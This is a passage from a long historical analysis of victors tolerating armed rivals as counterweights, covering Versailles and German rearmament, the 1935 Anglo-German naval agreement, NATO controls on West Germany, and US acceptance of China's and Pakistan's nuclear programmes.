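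Sharp (2012) says in *If I Had to Go to Paris Again …* that Lloyd George also did not want to leave France unchallenged on the continent, though he could not say so openly. According to the minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Paris Peace Conference 180.03401/147*, he told the other leaders that he feared the return of an imperial Russia more than he feared Bolshevism. British policy therefore had to consider three possible third powers, namely Bolshevik Russia, a restored imperial Russia, and France, an ally whose help Britain needed to keep Germany disarmed.

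The Allies disagreed about how large an army Germany should keep. Sharp gives these figures:

| Proposed by | Men | Recruitment of ordinary soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Foch, for France | 100,000 | Conscripts serving one year |
| Haig, for Britain | 200,000 or 250,000 | Not given |
| Bliss, for the United States | 400,000 | Not given |
| The military advisers together | 200,000 | Conscripts |
| Lloyd George | 200,000 | Volunteers |
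| Final treaty | 100,000 | Volunteers |

Haig thought Germany needed the larger army to keep order at home and defend itself. Lloyd George disliked conscription because he believed it encouraged militarism. Clemenceau, the French premier, warned that Germany would use a professional army as the core of a much bigger one. He eventually accepted a volunteer army but insisted on a limit of 100,000 men, and Lloyd George agreed.

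The Treaty of Versailles also banned tanks, submarines, an air force and the general staff. Allied officers would inspect Germany's disarmament, and Allied troops would occupy the Rhineland for up to fifteen years. The 100,000-man army Germany was allowed could put down a revolt, but it could not have held off the Soviet Union, which kept more than half a million men under arms even after it demobilised. With these terms, the Allies gave up using Germany as a counterweight, at least on land.

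### How Germany escaped the limits

In April 1922 Lloyd George held a conference at Genoa to bring both Germany and Soviet Russia back into the European economy. During the conference, the two signed a separate treaty at nearby Rapallo. Military cooperation grew out of this relationship, and the Soviet Union helped Germany evade the military limits that the Western victors had imposed. From the mid-1920s until 1933, German pilots trained at Lipetsk, in Russia, and the Germans set up a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing poison gas.

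The historian Ferguson notes that Germany was friendly to the Soviet Union and hostile to Poland throughout the 1920s. Germany and the Soviet Union had both lost territory to Poland, and neither had much reason to defend the peace settlement. Germany also had no quarrel with the Soviet Union comparable to its quarrel with the victors.

Germany also broke the rules elsewhere. A front company in the Netherlands kept German submarine designers in practice, and the army trained its soldiers to fill more senior posts when it expanded, much as Clemenceau had predicted. Most of this happened under the elected governments of the Weimar Republic, before Hitler came to power.

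The victors' will to enforce the limits weakened before the limits themselves did. Sharp reports that by January 1921 the British War Office had concluded that Germany had "ceased to be a military danger to the Allies" for a considerable time. It thought Germany needed 150,000 to 200,000 soldiers, and it was more tolerant than the French of paramilitary groups with some 600,000 members, which it considered useful for preserving order. Britain judged disarmament by the weapons destroyed and units disbanded, while France also wanted to break Germany's "military spirit", which inspectors could not measure.

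Sharp notes that Germany complied when Britain and France worked together, as they did at the Spa conference in 1920, but that it could too often play them off against each other. Lloyd George had offered to defend France against a future German attack, to persuade Clemenceau not to detach the Rhineland from Germany. But he made his offer depend on a matching American one, and when the United States failed to ratify its treaty, the British guarantee lapsed too. Some British officials wanted to replace it because they thought a secure France would be more generous to Germany, while others thought a guarantee would make France more stubborn. Britain and France never agreed on terms.

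The inspectors left Germany in 1927 and the last occupying troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early. In the memorandum where he warned of Bolshevism, Lloyd George had written that it was "idle to endeavor to impose a permanent limitation of armaments upon Germany" unless the victors limited their own, which they never did on land. In December 1932 Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted in principle that Germany was entitled to equal rights in armaments, and Hitler became chancellor the following month. In March 1935 he announced that Germany had an air force and would introduce conscription to raise 36 divisions.

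Britain and France had larger forces than Germany when it began to rearm in secret and for some time afterwards. But they lacked Fearon's second way out, a commitment to fight later. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, neither used force to remove them.

### The naval agreement of 1935

Three months after Hitler announced conscription, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany exceed the naval limits of Versailles. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), dated 18 June, accepted a German offer to limit its fleet to 35% of the total tonnage of the British and Commonwealth fleets. Germany could have submarines, which Versailles had banned, up to 45% of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage. It could match that tonnage in full after giving notice and holding a "friendly discussion" with Britain.

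The notes called the arrangement "a permanent and definite agreement". Germany promised to keep to the ratio in all circumstances, even if other countries built more ships, though it could ask Britain to examine the situation if that construction was exceptional. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, says the British government hoped to prevent a naval race like the one before 1914 and to preserve its supremacy at sea. Both aims concern the threat from Germany, so the agreement is weak evidence that Britain wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

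The promise barely restricted Germany at the time. Germany's fleet was so small that its shipyards would need years to reach 35%, and its surface fleet was still below that level when war broke out in 1939.

Germany then began to loosen the terms. In December 1938 it claimed its right to as many submarines as Britain, citing Soviet naval power as one of its reasons. Germany was now using the need to face the third power to justify building the weapons that would be most dangerous to British shipping.

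On 27 April 1939, four weeks after Britain promised to defend Poland, Germany denounced the whole agreement. The German Government argued in its memorandum that its offer had naturally depended on a friendly British policy. The British Government pointed out in its *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* that the notes of 1935 had expressly described the agreement as permanent. Britain had the better reading of the text, but this did not save the agreement, which had lasted less than four years.

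### How much of British leniency was balancing

Some prominent British politicians saw Germany as a useful check on the Soviet Union. Lloyd George, by then out of office, told the House of Commons in November 1934 that Conservatives would soon look to Germany as the bulwark against communism in Europe. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, told a group of Conservative MPs in July 1936 that if there had to be fighting in Europe, "I should like to see the Bolshies and the Nazis doing it". Lord Halifax, then a senior minister, visited Hitler in November 1937 and acknowledged that Germany was seen as a barrier to Bolshevism. These remarks show that the idea was familiar at the top of British politics, but not that it decided policy.

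Historians' accounts suggest that balancing was seldom the main motive. In Sharp's account, it mattered most in 1919, when fear of Bolshevism and of an unchallenged France helps to explain why Lloyd George wanted a larger German army. Even then, he was as committed as the French to disarming Germany, because he saw this as a step towards general disarmament. Britain was later patient with Germany partly because it believed Germany was unable to carry out the treaty, whereas France thought Germany was unwilling.

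Guilt had more influence on attitudes to the treaty as a whole. Sharp says that *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, which the economist John Maynard Keynes published six months after the signing, gave Britain a bad conscience. Keynes mainly attacked the reparations bill, but a public that thought the treaty unjust was unlikely to support a war to enforce its military clauses. Money mattered as well. Lloyd George hoped to regain Germany as a trading partner, and Britain's army was so overstretched that it had to withdraw troops supervising a vote on the future of Upper Silesia.

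Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, explain British policy toward Germany in the 1930s mainly by British weakness. They argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent a war. In their view, by the Rhineland crisis of 1936 those leaders thought that the military balance already favoured Germany but that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. If so, Britain had reason to buy time against Germany, which is hard to reconcile with wanting Germany strong. The argument remains contested, and Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) published an exchange of replies to it in *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s*.

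Powell gives more weight to uncertainty about what Hitler wanted. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, hoping to find one that would satisfy him. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, a senior Foreign Office official was prepared to believe this was the first step in an eastward expansion but warned against rushing to conclusions. A few days before the war began, Halifax, by then foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell argues that war came as Britain learned more about Germany and realised it was unwilling to meet German demands. If Britain's chief aim had been to turn Germany against the Soviet Union, it would have had much less reason to object to German expansion in the east.

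In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland. Stalin could offer Hitler something that Britain could not, and Germany, the spared rival, came to terms with the third power it was supposed to balance just when its opposition mattered most. Germany did attack the Soviet Union in June 1941, but only after it had conquered most of western Europe, including France. Anyone who had predicted in 1935 that the two would fight would have been right, but the war between them came too late to protect France.

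### From permanent disarmament to twelve divisions

In 1945 the victors meant to disarm Germany for good. Roosevelt and Churchill had endorsed a plan by Henry Morgenthau, the American treasury secretary, to close the Ruhr's heavy industry and turn Germany into a mainly agricultural country. They soon dropped it, but at Potsdam in August 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on complete disarmament. The next year the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, proposed a treaty in which the four occupying powers would keep Germany disarmed for at least 25 years. The Soviet Union rejected it.

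The alliance with the Soviet Union broke down over the following years, and in 1949 the western occupation zones became the Federal Republic, or West Germany, which had no army. In the spring of 1950 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended giving it one, but President Truman dismissed the idea as militaristic in mid-June, nine days before North Korea invaded South Korea.

Germany was also divided, and the Soviet Union was building up an armed police force in the eastern half. NATO, the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries had formed in 1949, had only about a dozen divisions on the continent, far fewer than the Soviet Union. In August 1950 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, offered to contribute troops to a European army. In September Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told the British and French foreign ministers that the United States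 would send more divisions to Europe and provide a supreme commander, but that it wanted German units too. Washington had opposed German rearmament until it feared a Soviet attack that the existing forces could not stop, so its motive was plainly to balance the Soviet Union.

France had fought Germany three times since 1870, and its government refused to accept a German army. France also had much of its army in Indochina, so German troops might soon outnumber French ones in Europe. In October 1950 the French premier, René Pleven, proposed a European army under a European defence minister. It would include German soldiers in the smallest possible units, and West Germany would have no defence ministry or general staff of its own.

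After long negotiations this became the European Defence Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to set up in a treaty of May 1952. Two months before they signed, Stalin offered the Western powers a reunified Germany that could have its own armed forces if it stayed neutral. Historians disagree about whether he meant it. Adenauer opposed the offer, and the Western governments did not take it up. Stalin was trying to outbid them for Germany, as he had in 1939, but this time his troops occupied a large part of the country.

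The plan failed when the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 on 30 August 1954 to stop considering the treaty. To control German forces, France would have had to merge most of its own army in Europe into the same organisation, while Britain stayed outside. Many of the deputies who opposed the treaty worried more about losing the French army than about German rearmament.

### The controls of 1954

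Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, put together a replacement within weeks. Under the Paris Agreements of October 1954, West Germany would have a national army and join NATO, but on conditions:

- West Germany would assign its combat forces to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American, who had a say in where they were stationed and without whose consent they could not redeploy. It would have no independent command able to plan and direct a large war.
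- It would not produce atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It also gave up producing long-range missiles, strategic bombers and large warships unless its allies agreed otherwise.
- Its army would have no more than twelve divisions, and the armed forces as a whole about 500,000 men. Raising the ceiling required the unanimous consent of the Western European Union, a group made up of Britain and the six countries of the failed defence community.
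- American, British, French and other Allied troops would stay on German soil. Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent for as long as most of its partners in the Western European Union wanted them there, except in an emergency overseas.

Adenauer also promised never to use force to reunify Germany or change its borders. The United States, Britain and France declared that a government that broke such rules would lose its right to their protection. West Germany needed that protection because Soviet divisions were stationed across the border, so the Soviet threat made the promise easier to believe.

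The National Assembly accepted the package in December by a narrow majority. France now had a lasting commitment of British and American troops, which its governments had failed to get between the wars.

Adenauer had given up producing nuclear weapons in West Germany, but not acquiring them or helping to make them elsewhere. In 1957 and 1958 his government discussed joint production with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power and ended the talks. West Germany did not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1969. Even a democratic ally with foreign troops on its soil tested the limits of its commitment when it began to doubt American protection.

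West Germany's conventional army grew more slowly than the agreements allowed. Rearmament was unpopular with many of its citizens, and its twelfth division did not come under NATO until 1965.

Japan went through a similar change under different controls. Its 1947 constitution, drafted by American officials, renounced war and armed forces. In July 1950, when American troops left Japan for Korea, General Douglas MacArthur authorised a "police reserve" of 75,000 men, which became the Self-Defence Forces in 1954. The United States had little trouble restraining Japan but struggled to make it the counterweight it wanted, because it pressed for a much larger army than Japan was willing to pay for. American bases and a security treaty protected Japan and also reassured the countries it had invaded. Australia and New Zealand obtained their own treaty with the United States in 1951, when they were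 being asked to accept a peace that set no limit on Japanese arms.

### Why the later controls held

The victors allowed West Germany about five times as many soldiers as Versailles had allowed all of Germany. They could do this because the 1954 arrangements limited how West Germany could use its army more than they limited the army's size.

| | After 1919 | After 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the army | 100,000 men | Twelve divisions, within total forces of about 500,000 |
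| Command in war | German | NATO |
| Limits on the other side | None on land | Ceilings on the NATO forces of France, Italy and the Benelux countries as well |
| Allied troops in Germany | In the Rhineland, until 1930 | Throughout the Cold War |
| Guarantee to France | Lapsed when the United States withdrew | NATO, with American and British troops already in place |

West German divisions were stationed between Dutch, British, Belgian and American ones along the border with the Soviet bloc. They could fight alongside their neighbours against an attack from the east, but they would have had great difficulty turning west. A control like this can let a rival grow strong against the third power while its chance of beating the victor hardly rises, as in the numerical example. The Versailles limits could not do this, because every soldier Germany added was as much use against France as against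 the Soviet Union.

The two periods also differ in the cost of enforcement. Powell points out that a state may go to war simply because guarding against a threat forever would cost more than trying to remove it. In the 1920s the troops in the Rhineland were there only to watch Germany, and British taxpayers saw no reason to pay for them once Germany seemed harmless. After 1955 the United States kept roughly a quarter of a million soldiers in West Germany because of the Soviet Union, so watching the Germans cost it almost nothing extra. Without a Soviet threat, the controls on West Germany might have been less sturdy than they look.

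A change of regime cannot explain the difference by itself, since Germany became a democracy after both wars. The Weimar Republic let its army evade the treaty and lasted only fourteen years. In 1954 the Federal Republic was five years old, and many of its future officers had served Hitler. France demanded controls because nobody could yet know whether the Federal Republic would last. The controls probably mattered less over the following decades, as the democracy became established. The West German army answered to parliament more than the army of the 1920s ever had.

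Occupation did more to change Germany after 1945 than after 1918. The German government signed the armistice of 1918 while its troops were still on foreign soil, and Sharp thinks no likely revision of Versailles would have satisfied people who believed they had not lost. In 1945 the Allies took over the whole country and governed it for four years, removing the old leadership and deciding which parties could operate. Occupation also gave West Germany a serious quarrel with the third power, the Soviet Union, which held the eastern part of the country. Germany had no such quarrel in the 1920s, and the Western powers had not planned the later one.

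France probably accepted German rearmament because of the American guarantee. It had rejected less frightening versions that lacked the guarantee, or at least did not include Britain. The guarantee also gave West Germany a reason not to build its own nuclear weapons. But its effect is hard to separate from those of the new regime and the long occupation, because West Germany had all three at once. Japan had all three too, but no multinational command or treaty ceiling on its forces. This suggests that those controls were not always necessary, although Japan was also an island that had chosen to keep its army small.

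The last test came in 1990, as the Soviet threat receded. The four wartime allies gave up their remaining rights over Germany in return for new limits on its military. A reunified Germany promised to keep its forces to 370,000 troops. It also renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons again, and this time the pledge covered possession. The Soviet Union, which the German army had been rebuilt to oppose, accepted that Germany would stay in NATO.

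## Accepting a rival's nuclear weapons: the United States and China

West Germany put its new army under NATO command and promised not to make nuclear weapons, but China accepted no such limits. When China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, the United States did not recognise its government and had fought its army in Korea a decade earlier. By early 1972, American officials wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so they were offering it intelligence on Soviet forces. China kept its nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed and still has them.

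### What changes when a capability cannot be taken back

A victor that leaves a rival with too large an army can resume the war, though with further losses. This option soon disappears once the rival has nuclear weapons, because an attacker has to destroy nearly all of them at once, and any that survive may be used against its cities. Even an attack before the first weapon is built can destroy the plants but leaves the rival with the knowledge to rebuild them.

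Tolerating a rival's nuclear weapons benefits a state only while the third power is dangerous, but the weapons endanger the state for as long as they exist. Suppose the rival, as a counterweight, spares the state 5 units of expected harm a year, while its weapons add 1 unit a year. After twenty years the state is 80 units ahead. If the third power then collapses, the state keeps that gain only if it can disarm the rival with little loss. Otherwise the weapons reduce the gain every year, and if the rival grows until they add 4 units of expected harm a year, the gain will be gone in another twenty years.

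The effect of attacking the rival's programme may not be permanent either. A strike that delays the weapons by five years saves 5 units at the original rate, however long the weapons would have lasted. The attacker can save more only if it is ready to strike again whenever the rival rebuilds.

Nuclear weapons ease one problem the United States faced with Iraq, whose army could not hold off Iran without also threatening Kuwait. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a much larger power but cannot occupy a neighbour. An October 1963 State Department study, quoted by the National Security Archive, concluded that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory.

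An arsenal's size is also a poor guide to what it can do. In December 1973 President Nixon asked the Soviet ambassador how soon China would catch up with the superpowers. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said the issue was China's ability to do extreme damage, which did not require a comparable force. Zenko notes in *You Might Have Missed*, a selection from the American records, that the Soviet Union had 16,000 nuclear weapons in 1973 and that roughly four decades later China still had only about 240. Nuclear strengths therefore do not add up as strengths did in the three-state example, and a victor could not make a rival's arsenal harmless by halving it.

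### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

In the early 1960s, U.S. officials saw the Soviet Union as a possible partner against China. President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear plants or attacking them with covert paramilitary forces, as Burr and Richelson found in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

The records in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001) show how often these plans depended on Moscow. In January 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman told Kennedy that working with the Soviet Union might "compel China to stop nuclear development", and that both governments also wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of German hands. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered everything from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on China's weapons plants. They preferred to act jointly with the Soviet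 Union and admitted that even force might not make China accept a ban on nuclear tests.

In May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, for a private exchange about China, but Dobrynin instead objected to American plans to share nuclear weapons with NATO allies. In July Kennedy told Harriman, who was negotiating a test ban in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

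The most influential case against attacking China's nuclear programme came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. He argued that the United States could not be sure of destroying the whole programme, that China could rebuild it, and that the political damage from an attack would last a long time. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" between the two countries. He expected China to probe its borders and support revolutions much as it already did, and concluded that American policy did not need to change.

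In September 1964, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked, unilateral attack on China's nuclear facilities, but they still hoped for joint action with the Soviet Union. When Bundy raised the subject with Soviet ambassador Dobrynin later that month, Dobrynin indicated that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one about three weeks later.

Robert Johnson's argument for restraint did not depend on using China to balance the Soviet Union. The closest thing to a balancing argument in Burr and Richelson's documents is a September 1963 conversation in which Bundy refused to sponsor an invasion of the mainland from Taiwan, partly because it might bring Moscow and Beijing back together. The United States accepted China's bomb because trying to stop it seemed to have serious drawbacks and might not work, and only later found a use for a strong China.

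### The Soviet question in 1969

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri in March 1969, and border clashes continued through the summer. On 12 August, American intelligence agencies wrote in a *National Intelligence Estimate* (1969) that, for the first time, it was reasonable to ask whether a major war between the Soviet Union and China might break out soon.

Two days later Nixon met his National Security Council in California. Kissinger, then his national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that Nixon startled his colleagues by saying it was against American interests for China to be "smashed" in such a war. According to the State Department's summary of the records, the meeting reached no decisions, but Nixon and Kissinger agreed to make clear that the United States would not support a Soviet attack.

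On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Documents collected in Burr (2001) show that US officials disagreed about what the question meant and how to respond. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, thought a limited war was "by no means a disaster for the US" and might be a "solution" to the problem of Chinese nuclear weapons, but academic consultants argued that a Soviet attack could strengthen Mao and destabilise Asia and Europe.

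William Rogers, the secretary of state, treated Davydov's question as a curiosity in an assessment he sent Nixon, and put the chance of an attack on the nuclear sites below fifty-fifty. Kissinger wrote in the margin of another memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". On 29 September he told Nixon that the Soviets might be trying to create the impression that they were secretly consulting Washington. He asked Nixon to approve instructions for American diplomats to deplore the reports of a planned strike. Nixon initialled the request, but Burr could not establish whether the instructions went out.

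The United States supported China's survival and would object to an attack on China, but had no plan to defend it. According to the State Department's summary, if war came, officials planned to emphasise American impartiality, urge both sides not to use nuclear weapons and keep American forces away from the fighting.

The American attitude probably did little to prevent a war. In June, State Department specialists had doubted that the Soviets would bomb China's nuclear sites, because doing so could not "permanently remove the Chinese military threat". Robert Johnson had raised the same objection to a possible American attack in 1964. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, met his Soviet counterpart in September and agreed to border talks soon afterwards. CIA analysts thought China had "flinched" under Soviet threats. But Zhou also told the French ambassador he had noticed that Washington was not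 trying to worsen the tension, and this helped to start a conversation between the American and Chinese governments.

### From restraint to assistance

The evidence for a balancing motive is better in 1972 than in any of the earlier cases. On 14 February, a week before Nixon arrived in Beijing, the White House taping system recorded Kissinger saying that his purpose with China was "to use it as a counterweight to Russia, not for its local policy". The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XVII* prints the conversation, in which he also called the Chinese as dangerous as the Russians and more dangerous "over an historical period". He thought it useful that China did not yet have global strength. If the United States later sided with Russia against China, in a "reverse Kissinger", China would still have its nuclear weapons.

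Washington was already helping China as well as tolerating it. In January 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, told Zhou that the United States wanted to maintain China's "viability", and offered him American assessments of the Soviet threat without asking for anything in return. Kissinger also gave the Chinese regular accounts of his talks with Moscow. Before the Moscow summit of May 1972 he assured China's UN ambassador that Nixon would agree to nothing that hurt Chinese interests, according to the State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*.

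Intelligence could make China's existing forces more effective without adding to them, but its value depended on China's trust. By early 1971 the United States was exaggerating the Soviet threat to encourage China to seek closer ties, so Zhou had reason to check what he was told.

The policy could also have drawn the United States into a war. During the India-Pakistan war of December 1971, Kissinger and Haig asked Nixon what he would do if China intervened. On the tape two months later, Kissinger recalled that Nixon had "in effect said we'd back it", and added that a future president might face the same decision. In March 1973 he told Nixon of Leonid Brezhnev's view that China must at all costs be prevented from having a nuclear programme. Kissinger wanted to tell the Chinese this. He did not think the United States could let the Russians "jump the Chinese", and Nixon agreed.

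After establishing diplomatic relations in 1979, the two countries began to cooperate in more practical ways. The United States had just lost the listening posts in Iran that it had used to monitor Soviet missile tests, and China let it use new ones in Xinjiang. The United States allowed sales of non-lethal military equipment to China in 1980, relaxed controls on technology exports in 1983, and from 1984 let China buy weapons through the American government.

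These sales were modest. China bought torpedoes, artillery-locating radars and machinery for making shells. The largest project, worth about half a billion dollars, was to put American electronics into Chinese fighters. American officials favoured equipment for stopping tanks, aircraft and submarines, which would help China more against a Soviet invasion than against Taiwan. But China could move radars and fighters to face Taiwan, and engineers who learned to build such equipment could build more of it.

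### What the United States gained

China tied down a large Soviet army. Zhou told Kissinger he was worried by a million Soviet troops on China's northern frontier. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had about fifty divisions facing China, roughly a quarter of its ground forces.

The Soviet build-up had begun in the mid-1960s, several years before Nixon's visit, and Moscow mostly raised new divisions for the Chinese border instead of taking them from Europe. NATO therefore faced about as many Soviet troops as before. It benefited because the additional troops were thousands of kilometres away and the Soviet Union had to pay for them. Washington's share of the credit depends on whether the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked China or China would have made peace with Moscow, and neither is certain.

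The opening also worried Soviet leaders. The CIA's *Soviet Thinking About the Danger of a Sino-US Rapprochement* examined their fear that American gestures would turn Chinese strength further against the Soviet Union. Within weeks of the July 1971 announcement that Kissinger had visited Beijing, Brezhnev invited Nixon to Moscow, where they signed two arms control agreements in May 1972. But the arms talks had begun in 1969, and Brezhnev also wanted American trade and recognition of Europe's borders. *"Playing a Game," Finding a "Lever"*, a study of the Kissinger–Dobrynin talks, argues that the policy worked less by crudely playing Communist leaders off against each other than by influencing their perceptions and emotions, an effect that is real but hard to measure.

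Zhou described one drawback of the rapprochement to Haig in January 1972. He thought the Soviet Union had become more active in South Asia because China and the United States were drawing together. The Soviet Union and India had been negotiating a treaty for two years and signed it less than a month after Nixon announced his trip. Nixon also got less help with Vietnam than he had hoped. China kept sending weapons to North Vietnam, whose army took Saigon in 1975.

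None of these gains came mainly from China's bomb. The Soviet Union kept divisions along the Chinese border because the border was long, China's army was large and the two countries were in a bitter quarrel. The listening posts depended only on a suitable location. China's nuclear weapons made it riskier for the Soviet Union to end the arrangement by force, but in 1969 China had few of them and hardly any missiles that could reach far into Soviet territory.

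### The exit problem

The reasons for helping China disappeared within about three years. Mikhail Gorbachev went to Beijing in May 1989 to end the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China. On 4 June Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, possibly many more, while suppressing the protests around Tiananmen Square. President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales to China the next day. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

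Bush could stop selling China equipment, but he could not take back its arsenal or what its engineers had learned. Russia, which had inherited most of the Soviet army that China was supposed to hold back, soon began selling China modern fighters, and later submarines and destroyers. By ending its own sales, the United States lost the little influence it had over the weapons China acquired.

China had about 600 nuclear warheads by 2025, with many more expected, and American planners now regard its army as their most serious opponent. On one reading, the United States used China against a declining power for twenty years and helped to preserve a stronger one. Kissinger's remark about which country was more dangerous in the long run suggests that this outcome was foreseeable, though the people who made the policy did not have to deal with it themselves.

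Defenders of American tolerance reply that it explains little of China's later strength. China's economy grew from about $360 billion in 1990 to more than $18 trillion in 2024. An economy that large can support a large nuclear arsenal and a modern navy regardless of what happened in 1969 or 1972. For more than a decade after the Cold War, China kept only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States. Its rapid nuclear expansion came much later, with money and technology it did not have when Nixon visited. Bombing China's nuclear plants in 1964 might have delayed its first test by several years, but it would not have prevented the economic reforms that began in 1978, and it would have given China a lasting reason for revenge.

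This reply is convincing about the bomb but less so about the wider relationship. The United States gave China normal trading terms in 1980, when both still feared the Soviet Union, and American markets, investment and universities helped China grow. Yet Congress made those terms permanent only in 2000, nine years after the Soviet collapse. Supporters hoped for profits and a more liberal China, and they no longer needed a counterweight to Moscow. Much of the harm to American interests therefore came from decisions that Washington could still have made differently after 1991. It could not have disarmed China, but it could have reconsidered how quickly to help China's economy grow.

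### Other tolerated nuclear programmes

Research on nuclear proliferation supports part of the balancing argument. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that states are more likely to help another state that threatens a shared enemy by providing weapon designs, bomb-grade material or the plants that produce it. They are less likely to help if they can project military power over the recipient, since its bomb would restrict what they could do. This may explain why the United States, which can send forces almost anywhere, usually opposes new nuclear states, even friendly ones.

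Kroenig's finding is about suppliers, most of which were helping partners, so it gives little direct support for tolerating a rival. But one of his cases shows what can happen when a partner becomes a rival. The Soviet Union helped China build its nuclear industry in the late 1950s, when both opposed the United States, and then withdrew its help in 1959 and 1960. In 1969, Davydov asked the US government about bombing the nuclear facilities that the Soviet Union had helped China build.

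Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offer an explanation in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that does not require a third power. They argue that a state gets the bomb only if it faces a serious threat, has no reliable ally to protect it from that threat, and is strong enough or well enough protected that attacking it to stop the programme would do the attacker too much harm. A weak state without a strong protector seldom meets the last condition. Iraq, which Israel bombed in 1981 and the United States fought in 1991, never built a weapon. China was poor in 1964, but it was huge and had fought American troops to a stalemate in Korea. Debs and Monteiro's explanation fits Robert Johnson's reasoning better than balancing does.

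The Soviet threat clearly led Washington to tolerate Pakistan's nuclear programme. President Carter cut off aid in April 1979 because Pakistan was building a plant to enrich uranium. Soviet troops invaded neighbouring Afghanistan that December, and the United States needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell it F-16 fighters. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, told him in 1982 that Pakistan was breaking its nuclear promises, but the aid continued. A 1985 law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, which Reagan and then Bush did. In October 1990, twenty months after Soviet forces had left Afghanistan, Bush refused and most aid stopped.

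| Programme | Relationship | Third power | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, helped by the Soviet Union in the 1950s | Ally | United States | Enemy of the Soviet Union by 1969 |
| Israel, helped by France in the 1950s and 1960s | Partner | Egypt | Kept its weapons after France ended the partnership |
| China, tolerated by the United States from 1964 | Rival, then informal partner from 1971 | Soviet Union, but only from 1969 | Rival again after the Cold War |
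| Pakistan, tolerated by the United States in the 1980s | Partner | Soviet Union | Tested weapons in 1998 |

Of the countries whose nuclear programmes the United States accepted, only China was a rival at the time, and the United States did not accept China's programme in 1964 because of the Soviet Union. The United States could threaten to withhold aid from Pakistan, but it could not stop Pakistan's programme without losing Pakistani help, which it wanted more.

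The cases are also connected. Robert Johnson warned in June 1964 that China's bomb would give India a reason to build its own. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan, which had lost a war to India in 1971, was determined to match it. China then helped Pakistan do so. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, it handed over nuclear warhead plans it had bought from Khan's network, and some of the notes on them were in Chinese.

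## What studies of many wars and alliances show

Carthage, France, Germany, Iraq and China are famous cases because something dramatic followed the decision to spare them. Historians have less to explain when a victor destroys its rival and has no trouble afterwards. Rome razed Carthage in 146 BC and no third power took advantage of it, but people seldom mention this when they discuss whether to leave a rival armed.

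This can mislead badly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 50 victors spare their rivals and 50 destroy them, and 10 in each group come to regret it. Historians write about all 20 failures and about 10 of the successful sparings, which make good stories about statesmanship, but ignore the 40 destructions that led to no later trouble. Someone who read all their books would conclude that sparing a rival fails half the time and destroying one always fails, when in fact each fails one time in five.

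Studies that begin with a full list of wars or alliances avoid this problem, although none of them asks quite the right question.

### Whether balancing prevents dominance

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, found no general tendency towards balance in eight case studies of international systems outside modern Europe. The cases cover more than 2,000 years and include ancient Assyria, Rome, India and China. This finding is evidence against Waltz's claim that balances tend to form, so it gives a victor that destroys its rival less reason to hope that other states will contain the third power instead.

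In several of these systems, one state conquered most of the others. Threatened states left the fighting to their neighbours, failed to copy the conqueror's reforms, or realised too late which state was the main danger. Qin, which unified China in 221 BC, broke up opposing coalitions partly by making separate deals with their members. Eight systems are too few for statistical analysis, but Waltz's claim was so general that a few clear exceptions are strong evidence against it.

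*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the research at book length. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), the political scientist Daniel Nexon summarised his review of four volumes on the subject. He thought their combined evidence ruled out the stronger versions of the theory. A weaker version might hold, but it would have to separate what states do to balance from the prediction that a balance will result.

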